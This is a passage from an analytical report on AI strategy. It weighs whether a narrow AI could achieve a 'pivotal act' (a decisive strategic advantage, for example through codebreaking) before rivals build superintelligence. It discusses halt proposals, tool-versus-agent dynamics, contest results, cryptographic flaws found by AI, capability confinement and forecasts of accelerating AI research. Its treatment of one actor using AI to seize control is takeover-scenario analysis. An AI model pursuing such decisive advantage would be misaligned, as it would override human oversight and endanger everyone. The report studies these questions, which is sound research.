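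This became a major dispute in the LessWrong discussion of *AI 2040*. One reader thought researchers would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted governments to restrict who could learn about advances in AI, as the United States restricts knowledge of military radar, and to station American and Chinese officials permanently in each other's laboratories. Plan A does almost the opposite, requiring companies to publish their research ideas. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this openness because it would let people see which developments were dangerous and stop them.

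Defenders of the plan replied that it does try to slow algorithmic progress, and one estimated that about 90% of it depends on large amounts of computing power anyway. Another commenter saw a problem with secrecy, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew about a very efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out. The first reader accepted that this would still be very bad, but preferred it to letting everyone have the algorithm.

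Plan A also lets the number of chips keep growing while it holds algorithms back, so an unexpected discovery could suddenly make a huge stock of hardware much more dangerous. Another reader suggested tightly restricting the supply of chips instead and letting algorithms improve slowly, which might gain 15 to 30 years. This seems safer against a sudden discovery, but governments would have to give up much of the economic growth that Plan A offers as a reason to sign.

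The objection from 2022 therefore puts a time limit on a halt, and MIRI's interest in human enhancement fits poorly with a short one. In the same discussion, one of the plan's authors thought it almost impossible to raise the whole population's intelligence substantially within 30 years. A small group of enhanced researchers might be enough for MIRI's purposes, but if they were enhanced as embryos, they would need about two decades to grow up and learn the subject. The author also worried that enhanced people might build superintelligence faster.

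### Drawing a legal line

A law that halts general AI but permits narrow tools has to define the difference. Aguirre calls a system narrow if its makers designed and trained it for a fixed and quite limited range of tasks. AlphaFold clearly fits this definition. Language models are harder to classify. Some people call them narrow because their makers initially train them only to predict text, but Aguirre disagrees because predicting text well takes many different abilities. Regulators would therefore have to test what a system can do as well as ask how its makers trained it, especially since GPT-4 had abilities that its makers had not predicted.

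A system can also change category after regulators approve it. A model that only answers questions may become an agent when somebody connects it to other software and lets it act on its answers. Aguirre tries to prevent this by calling a system passive only if it would remain so after modest changes. But he concedes that it would be hard to keep a very capable general system from becoming autonomous, and that greatly increasing any of the three properties tends to increase the others. Yudkowsky made much the same point with his red and blue cars.

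Combining tools raises another difficulty. Aguirre would allow developers to join many limited components into a system that is highly general and capable as a whole, as long as people could follow and control what it did. The law would then depend on how well people controlled the system, which is harder to measure than the size of a training run.

Supporters of a halt do not need a perfect definition of narrow AI. In Aguirre's scheme, developers have to prove that a system deserves lighter treatment, so doubtful cases get the stricter treatment. His caps apply to every system, narrow or general, and most existing narrow systems are far below them. Barnett and Scher rely less on the distinction because they want to stop dangerous activities, but they expect these to be hard to tell from harmless ones that use the same infrastructure.

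This would probably work well enough for ordinary products, but less well for a narrow system strong enough to carry out a pivotal act. Under Aguirre's rules, nobody would need permission to train a system that was strong only in intelligence, as long as it stayed below the caps. That could include a superhuman codebreaker. Aguirre sees a similar problem with an AI expert in virology, and says it should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. If governments applied the same reasoning to codebreaking and weapons design, they would restrict the tools that someone planning a pivotal act would want to build.

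### Whether permitted tools would bring general AI back

Aguirre's examples of acceptable tools include advanced coding assistants and AI-powered research tools, both of which could help people design better learning algorithms. If they doubled the pace of algorithmic improvement, the cap would weaken a hundredfold in two and a half years instead of five.

His accounting rules would stop developers from evading the cap by training a new model on an older model's output, because the computation behind the older model would also count towards the cap. But the count would stop wherever a person had significantly changed the input. If a tool suggested an idea for an algorithm and a researcher developed the idea, the tool's computation would probably not count.

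Barnett and Scher suggest looking at how much a model speeds up AI research, and mention a fivefold speedup as one possible threshold at which governments should not allow a model to spread. This would catch a dangerous research tool however narrow it was, but a tool that tripled the pace of research could still shorten a halt considerably. Plan A would prohibit any rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration caused by automated AI research, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo.

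The same kinds of tools could also make a halt easier to enforce. Aguirre wants governments to use AI to rewrite vulnerable software, secure the controls on chips, and prove mathematically that a person can shut a system down. Researchers can currently write such proofs only for short programs and simple properties. He hopes that AI will extend them to large programs and eventually to AI systems, which would give people a reason to trust a more general system when the halt ended.

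Much more help is expected under Plan A, since its permitted systems would match the best human researchers, but those systems could also design their own successors. A halt that allowed only narrow tools would avoid much of that danger, but people would have to do most of the alignment work themselves before the agreement broke down.

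## Can a specialised system be strong enough, and first?

No government has halted the development of general AI, so anyone planning a pivotal act with a narrow system has to build it while general systems keep improving. In programming and mathematics contests, general models passed specialised systems within about a year, but in protein structure prediction, weather forecasting and chess, specialised systems have led for much longer. Whether a narrow system could be strong enough first therefore depends largely on which of these fields a pivotal act most resembles.

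### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people could have everything a superintelligence might offer without building a single superintelligent agent. In his model, "comprehensive AI services", many systems each do a bounded kind of task, such as translation or engineering design. One of the services is developing new services, so the collection can grow to cover almost every task. Drexler expects the collection to improve quickly because AI research also consists of tasks that people can automate one by one.

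The bounds limit a service's job but allow it broad knowledge. A translation system might translate better if it knew a great deal about psychology, history and chemistry, but its job would still end with the translation. Developers who select for quality and efficiency would favour versions that use no computation on anything else. Drexler also separates building a system from using it. A translator does not need to be able to develop AI, and its makers can test it thoroughly because it stays the same after release.

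Drexler uses this to propose an alternative to a pivotal act. If services reach a superintelligent level before anybody builds a superintelligent agent, people can use them to prepare for one. They would run design contests between simulated attackers and defenders, giving the attackers favourable assumptions and the defenders far more resources. They would then deploy the winning defences around the world and watch for physical threats. A hostile superintelligence that appeared later would be unable to take over the world. He thinks this would provoke less opposition than an aligned agent that seized control, because powerful governments would try to stop such an agent in advance.

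Drexler's proposal has its own timing problem, because the defences have to be in place before the first dangerous agent. A worldwide security system would make D long in the timing condition, B + D < G. Drexler also assumes that nobody opposes the preparations. He admits that his sketch raises more questions than it answers, including how governments that are both cautious and powerful would come to see it as in their interest.

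### Why competition may favour agents

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to doubt that bounded systems would stay ahead. Gwern calls an AI a tool if it only produces information for people to act on, and an agent if it acts by itself. The distinction does not match Drexler's exactly, because some of Drexler's services are agents with limited tasks.

Gwern argues on economic grounds that people slow a system down. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the program more than twice as fast. The better the software becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the person. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves that several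 programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

The other argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An AI that chooses which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiment to run next will learn more from the same resources. The same effect appears in statistical trials, where researchers who can stop as soon as the answer is clear often need only a fraction of the usual sample. Gwern also gives a short proof. An agent that only answers questions is a tool, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

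The proof compares the best possible system of each kind, so it doesn't show which kind people will build first or whether the agent's advantage is large. One objection is that models gain most of their intelligence from predicting static text, so training them to act adds comparatively little. But the people who wrote that text were pursuing goals, and a model trained only to predict it can already write plans.

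Drexler accepts that speed matters for tactical decisions, but thinks quality matters more in strategy, so leaders have little reason to hand strategic choices to a machine. This seems right for a government planning a pivotal act, because it would make a few large decisions and could take its time over them. His argument is less convincing for the research that comes first, where the pace depends on thousands of small decisions about what to try next. A team that needs a person to approve each one will fall behind.

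Developers have mostly done what Gwern predicted. They train models to predict text, then train them further to complete tasks, and sell them as agents. The website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book gives two reasons in *Aren't AIs just tools?*: training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, and companies want agents because their users do. Drexler took the variety of AI applications as evidence that no single general-purpose system would do world-class AI research. He was right that AI would speed up AI research step by step, but a few general models now do much of that work.

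### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) provides the most direct comparison. OpenAI's o1 was a general model trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI turned it into a specialised system, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary-school students.

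Engineers first gave o1 more training on difficult programming problems, then designed a contest strategy by hand. They split each problem into the parts that earn separate marks and had the model write 10,000 programs for each part. They grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted the best candidates, up to the human contestants' limit of 50 per problem.

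At the Olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Fifty submissions chosen at random would have averaged 156, so the strategy for choosing submissions added nearly 60 points. When OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi narrowly passed the gold medal threshold of about 360.

OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, the general successor to o1, without any strategy designed for the contest. o3 scored 395.64 with 50 submissions, which OpenAI selected from about a thousand attempts per problem by taking those that used the most computation. During training, o3 had learned part of what the engineers had built by hand. For some problems, it wrote a slow but reliable program and used it to check a faster one.

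Ratings on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, separate the effect of each step:

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (general) | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, with extra training on programming | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, also discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, with the full contest strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 (general) | 2724 | 99.8th |

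Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points, and o3 then scored 510 points higher than the specialised system. Specialisation was therefore worth about as much as a generation of general progress, but the lead was brief, since OpenAI published o3's results about five months after the Olympiad.

The comparison was uneven, because OpenAI tested o3 after the contest and had trained it with much more computation. Nobody reported what o3 would have scored with a strategy designed for it, which might have made a specialised system the top scorer again. o1-ioi was also not narrow in the way AlphaFold is, because it was a general model with extra training and presumably kept most of o1's other abilities.

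Specialised methods can also help a developer that is behind. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used a similar strategy with gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. They generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted programs from each group in turn. This earned a gold-medal score on the 2025 Olympiad, the first by an open-weight model. A group planning a pivotal act could use such methods to get ahead of the best general models, but its rivals could also use them to catch up.

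### Mathematics

Mathematics followed much the same course. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and earned 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

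A year later, general reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points on the 2025 problems, enough for gold. They read the questions and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, within the contestants' time limit.

The scores come from different exams, and neither system was a pure example of its type. Google DeepMind had given its general model extra training in mathematical reasoning and some advice on approaching Olympiad problems. AlphaProof had learned from about a million problems that a version of Gemini, Google's general model, had translated into Lean. The narrow system could not have arrived much before the general one, because its makers needed a general model to build it. This is a problem for any plan that relies on a long gap between the two.

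General models have since moved on to research. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) lists results from the months before July 2026: Google researchers used Gemini to settle several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, OpenAI researchers used GPT to resolve the unit distance conjecture, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 resolved the Jacobian conjecture. The narrow system in azsantosk's plan for a pivotal act was a theorem prover, but anyone following that plan today would probably start with a general model.

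### Where specialised systems have led

Protein structure prediction is the best example in favour of narrow AI. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. It had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out over decades. General language models did not do this first, and researchers who want a structure still have good reason to use a specialised program.

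Weather forecasting is similar. Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023), trained on 39 years of weather records, could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute and was more accurate than the leading conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures. GenCast (2024), which estimates the probability of different kinds of weather, beat the leading conventional system of its type on 97% of 1,320 measures. Both were compared with physics-based simulations, not with general AI, so the results show that a narrow system can be extremely good, but not that a general one couldn't match it.

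Specialised AI was still much better than general AI at chess in August 2025, when Google's Kaggle website held a tournament for general models. OpenAI's o3 won, but played far below the level of Stockfish, a specialised program that no human can beat. General models have improved since then, though few people have a reason to train one for chess because Stockfish is free.

These fields all have a huge number of examples, either from records or from games that a program plays against itself, and a clear measure of success. Their inputs and outputs also have a fixed form, such as a sequence of amino acids or a position on a board. A specialised system can devote all its capacity to that form, while a general model's knowledge of history and law is of little use.

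Programming and mathematics also have clear measures of success, but general models won there, probably partly because so much of the relevant knowledge exists as text and the reasoning transfers from one problem to another. The tasks in Turchin's plan look more like programming than like predicting protein structure. Codebreaking draws on mathematics and software, and forecasting what a government will do draws on almost every kind of knowledge. Designing nanotechnology is harder to classify, and the contest results do not settle Ngo's question to Yudkowsky about how it differs from predicting protein shapes.

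### General agents with specialised tools

A general model does not have to be good at chess if it can run Stockfish, or at predicting protein structures if it can run AlphaFold. This complicates the idea of a race between narrow and general systems. Once a narrow tool is available to everyone, a general agent can decide when to use it, prepare the inputs and act on the results. The tool gives its makers an advantage over their rivals only while they keep it to themselves.

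Anthropic described a mixed system of this kind in its July 2026 report. Researchers used Claude Mythos Preview, a general model, to look for flaws in cryptographic algorithms. Several copies worked together as agents, with access to published research and ordinary tools such as Python and the mathematics software Sage.

One target was HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that nobody has deployed. Experts had reviewed it for two years. In about 60 hours, and for roughly $100,000, the agents found an attack that halved its effective key size. The person supervising them had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave project management advice.

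Another target was a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The model's first responses were that no improvement was possible. After some encouragement, it worked for three days with only three substantive prompts, all essentially telling it to keep looking for something difficult. It found a way to make the best previous attack 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still completely impractical and does not break the full cipher.

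Turing's codebreaking machine, Turchin's main example of narrow AI, left most of the thinking to people. Here a general model did most of the thinking, specialised software did the calculations, and people checked the answer. The model developed the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month of checking to be confident that it was correct.

Anthropic also did not set out to build a specialist in computer security. Its model solved every problem in Cybench, a set of security challenges, at the first attempt. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the company did not explicitly train the model for its hacking skills, which came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. Yudkowsky's comparison of red and blue cars would lead us to expect this.

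### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, not in the software that implements it. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers do not have these flaws.

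The companies had already told the US government. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* on 2 December that three US agencies had confirmed discoveries affecting some systems "currently in use". Neither the agencies nor the companies named the systems, and the companies are withholding their methods.

This matters because codebreaking is on Turchin's list of narrow routes to a decisive advantage. If a specialised codebreaker made the discovery, that would be strong evidence that a narrow system can reach a strategically important ability first. Anthropic and OpenAI have said only that the models were unreleased, not whether the models had special training in cryptography or special tools.

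Anthropic and OpenAI's disclosures suggest that these abilities come from general models. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies attributed them to the companies' latest "frontier models", a term for the most advanced general systems. The companies say they test their models' cryptographic skills to learn what the models can do before release, which sounds like a routine product check. They are also adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop cryptographic attacks. There would be less need for these safeguards if only a purpose-built codebreaker could help.

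Anthropic's earlier work also supports this, since Claude Mythos Preview was a general model. On 30 November the company also published four theoretical papers, separate from the weaknesses in the joint statement, about lattices, the mathematics behind two of the newer standards. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reported that these results came from "unreleased Claude models" and have no practical effect on security today. General models with ordinary mathematical software therefore seem the most likely source of the December findings, though specialised training remains possible.

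Turchin was right that AI could make important progress in codebreaking before anyone had a superintelligence. But his plan also requires one state to have the ability while its rivals do not. Drexler, building on Bostrom's work, distinguishes a "supercapability", an ability that is enormous by present standards, from a "superpower", one that far exceeds what everybody else can do and so can belong to only one party at a time. Two competing companies found serious weaknesses within months of each other, so this ability looks like a supercapability rather than a superpower.

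The companies' response also reduces whatever advantage the discovery gave them. They expect to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their original schedule, and they are urging everyone else to hurry. Turchin's intelligence agency would have told nobody and read its rivals' messages for as long as it could. An agency may have done this with flaws it found, and we would not know from the public record. But reading a rival's messages does not stop the rival from training a model, so the agency would still have to use what it learned to gain control over AI research.

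### Can builders confine an ability?

If the strongest systems are general, a builder might try to get a narrow one by taking abilities away. Drexler suggested how this could work even when the only AI available is untrustworthy. Its owners would have it produce many "learning kernels", programs that contain little knowledge but can learn a wide range of tasks. They would keep the shortest ones that still learned well. Facts take up space, so selecting for short programs should remove knowledge of geography, history and human affairs. The owners could then train one of the remaining kernels on a single domain. Drexler points out that a world-beating Go program does not need to know that it is playing a game.

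A simpler method is to leave a subject out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing documents about dangerous biology before training models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models learned little about the subject and did as well as models trained on unfiltered data on unrelated tests. They still resisted relearning the material after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. But they could use the missing facts when someone supplied them in a prompt, as a search tool would.

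In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases about medicine, rather than whole documents, from the training data. This did less damage to the models' other knowledge and became more effective as the models grew. The largest filtered model handled medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation.

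Removing knowledge after training works less well. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, took models that had supposedly forgotten a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models then recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the rest, so the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge instead of erasing it.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tried to get the benefits of both approaches. They trained a small model to store what it learned about biology in a particular set of parameters, then deleted those parameters. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as much retraining as it did when a standard method was used to remove it after training.

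These results are encouraging for keeping a model ignorant of a subject. Yudkowsky's "behaviorist genie", which knows engineering but does not model minds, would be harder to build. A filter can find facts about viruses because they appear in a small share of documents, whereas almost everything people write contains evidence of how they think, bargain and deceive. Training on that text would teach the model about people, but removing it might leave the model unable to understand its instructions. AlphaFold avoids the problem because it is trained on protein data instead of text, but nobody has shown that a system trained this way can invent new technology.

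Planning and persuasion may also be harder to remove than facts because they are skills, which a model can rebuild from its other abilities. Digital Watch's account of Mythos Preview suggests that hacking can emerge this way. If a filter removed every document about computer security, a model that could program and reason well enough might still learn to hack, only later.

Confinement also has to withstand people who try to undo it. The LessWrong comment *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* raises the possibility that somebody could train a pivotal AI designed to know nothing of the world on real-world data until it became a general agent. The filtering experiments suggest that this would take considerable effort, but a state or a large company that stole the system would have the resources to do it.

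### From contests to a pivotal act

All the comparisons between specialised and general systems involve tasks that can be scored fairly quickly, such as Olympiad problems and weather forecasts. A pivotal act would take months or years, and its planners would get one attempt. Drexler's simulated contests between attackers and defenders are a way to provide practice and a score, but the simulation would have to include how governments behave. A state under threat would change its codes, move its computers and look for allies, while AlphaFold had no opponent reacting to its predictions.

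The record also reflects what companies chose to pay for. General models have attracted most of the money because one model can serve many customers, and OpenAI specialised o1 only for a contest. No company is publicly known to have spent the budget of a leading general model on a single narrow system for several years. A government could do this and might get a longer lead than o1-ioi had. But its engineers would be tempted to start from the best general model available, as OpenAI's did, and they would then have a general system to control.

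Finally, the contests don't measure G, the time until a rival has a superintelligence. The general model o3 overtook o1-ioi at programming contests before superintelligence had arrived. A narrow system could likewise lose its lead and still have time to finish its work. But its rivals would then have general models that could do the same job, find the same flaws and help defend against it. A plan that relies on surprise or superior ability could fail at that point, well before month G.

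## How much time is there?

Forecasts of the time until a superintelligence arrives became much shorter in November 2026, mainly because of new evidence from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems. In the timing condition, B + D < G, the shorter forecasts lower the estimate of G, the time until a rival has a superintelligence. They have much less bearing on B and D, the times needed to build a narrow system and to act with it.

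### How long a task AI can complete

METR tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can handle. It gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures or estimates how long each one takes a skilled person. For each model, it fits a curve relating task length to the chance of success. The model's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

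In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In an earlier analysis, METR (2026) found a doubling time of around seven months from 2019 to 2025.

If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months, by autumn 2028. At the older rate, this would take more than 43 months, until summer 2030. A model could complete year-long programming projects and still be poor at other work, so neither date is a forecast of superintelligence.

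The longest tasks are the hardest to measure. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated how long the others take. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) discusses a model whose time horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people and used unrealistic tasks. A computer can score the tasks, they involve no other agents, and few of them penalize mistakes or require the model to use scarce resources well. METR acknowledges these differences from real work. A pivotal act would differ from the tasks in all these ways, so a long time horizon is weak evidence that an AI could carry one out. It is better evidence that an AI could do AI research, much of which consists of programming and experiments with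 measurable results.

METR's November update added some tasks that require judgement, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

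### Faster research at Anthropic

METR's other November study had a larger effect on forecasts. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They compared the test scores of Anthropic's models over time, using an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that progress has roughly doubled in speed, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

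According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of this acceleration. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess is that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms, so if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve around 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because AI may not account for all of the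 speed-up.

Better algorithms require both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the pace of research grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to get 4 to 9 times as much done to double or triple the pace. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Allowing for that, Cotra estimates that AI must be making researchers about 10 times as productive, though she considers the figure very uncertain. Her estimate is close to the average of 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported for its best internal model, but people are often poor judges of how much a tool helps them.

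If better models speed up research further, and that research produces better models sooner, the acceleration will compound. In that case, Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration, but concluded that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training new models. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping.

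Outsiders can't check the most important step. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it in case it helped other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Anthropic may simply have started large-scale training of models to reason at length a year after OpenAI did. When OpenAI introduced such models in 2024, its models also began to improve about twice as fast. Nobody attributed that to AI doing the research, because AI agents were not good enough then. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but they showed a similar one in late 2025.

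This explanation is plausible, and it weakens one of METR's arguments. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, so a lasting speedup at Anthropic doesn't show that AI is responsible. METR may have better reasons in the part that Anthropic removed. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress could stay at its new speed without accelerating further, and a forecast that relies on compounding would be too early.

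### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2040*, responded to METR's study within a week. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecasts two milestones. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and is close to this report's definition of superintelligence.

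All of them now think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will dominate top experts before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | What it carries forward | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent improvement in AI's ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
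| Reported productivity | Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps | Mid-2028 |
| Automation at Anthropic | The share of research tasks that AI does with little help | Late 2027 |
| Gains per point of test score | How much more each improvement in AI speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Feedback between better AI and faster research | Some time in 2027 |
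| Filtered simulations | Simulated histories that match the current speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on the same recent acceleration, much of it at one company. The filtered simulations have a further weakness, because their February date comes from unusual runs of a model that had just failed to predict the current speed-up. Lifland and colleagues ran their existing model many times and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, which is how they read METR's estimate. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large.

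AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a long way in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December 2025, put fully automated programming three to five years later than its previous model had. By April 2026, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had brought his own median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group deserves credit for publishing these changes, but anyone planning around its dates should expect them to move again.

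Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Christiano, now a member of OpenAI's board, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or a government is overthrown. The magazine calls this forecast an outlier. Most people who worry about extreme risks from AI expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

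### Reasons to expect slower progress

The best evidence for a later date comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents completed real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them.

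On this evidence, the time horizon for real research at OpenAI is a few hours, far below the 27 hours METR found on its test tasks. But it is growing quickly. In October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the horizon at that level of success more than doubled in seven months.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google to argue that benchmarks have misled forecasters. Real work is messier than test tasks, and companies usually need AI to succeed more than half the time. Naam finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have under either the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend. If AI remains unreliable at some necessary parts of research, people will have to do those parts, and the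 pace of research will depend on how fast they work.

METR found the acceleration at Anthropic, but Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures. Both sets of evidence could be accurate if AI greatly speeds up research while people still choose the direction and correct mistakes. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The company expects that hard-to-automate tasks, and possibly a shortage of computing power, could slow progress.

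In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, gave a much later estimate. In February 2026, he used a model with only eight parameters to predict that AI would do 99% of AI research in about 2032. Kwa made this forecast before the November evidence, so it is probably too late by his own method, but it shows how much reasonable models can differ.

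G could therefore be little more than a year, or five or six years. METR's evidence makes the shorter estimates more credible than they were in the summer, but even people who take that evidence seriously are uncertain about 2027.

### How far ahead the leaders are

A developer planning a pivotal act needs to know how far ahead of its nearest rival it is. Suppose its narrow system will be ready t months before it could build a superintelligence itself, and the nearest rival is L months behind. The rival's superintelligence then arrives t + L months after the narrow system, so the plan works only if the time the act takes, D, is less than t + L. If t is six months, a three-month lead gives the developer nine months to complete the act, and a seven-month lead gives it thirteen.

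A lead of several months is realistic. In late 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that models anyone can download were about three months behind the best models overall. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. Both estimates are averages based on published models and predate the current generation.

The gap between the leading American companies can be much smaller. On 16 October 2026, an Anthropic model found the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had been a central assumption in theoretical computer science. OpenAI released its own refutation ten days later. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which each condition involves three true-or-false variables and the task is to satisfy every condition at once. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the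 hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables, however good the algorithm.

Anthropic and OpenAI reached the same famous result at nearly the same time, as they also did with the weaknesses in cryptography. If either had needed to be the only one with this ability, it would have had very little time to use it. The ten days between these dates do not measure Anthropic's lead, because one is a date of discovery and the other a date of release, and OpenAI's system may have found its algorithm earlier.

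Leads can also change quickly. OpenAI had the best models for a while after its progress sped up in 2024, but nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic caught up after its own progress sped up a year later. Public models don't show how far a company has got, because companies keep their newest models for internal use. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A rival that judged Anthropic by its public products would have underestimated how far behind it was.

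If AI-assisted research compounds, a small lead could become a large one. If a follower starts seven months behind and progresses at the old rate while the leader moves twice as fast, the leader gains another 12 months over a year. The follower would then need 19 months to reach the position the leader holds at that point. The longer lead would help a leader that wanted to pause and carry out a pivotal act.

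A developer could lose its lead to theft. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. A lead is less secure the more it depends on a few ideas and a file of model parameters.

### Time to build and time to act

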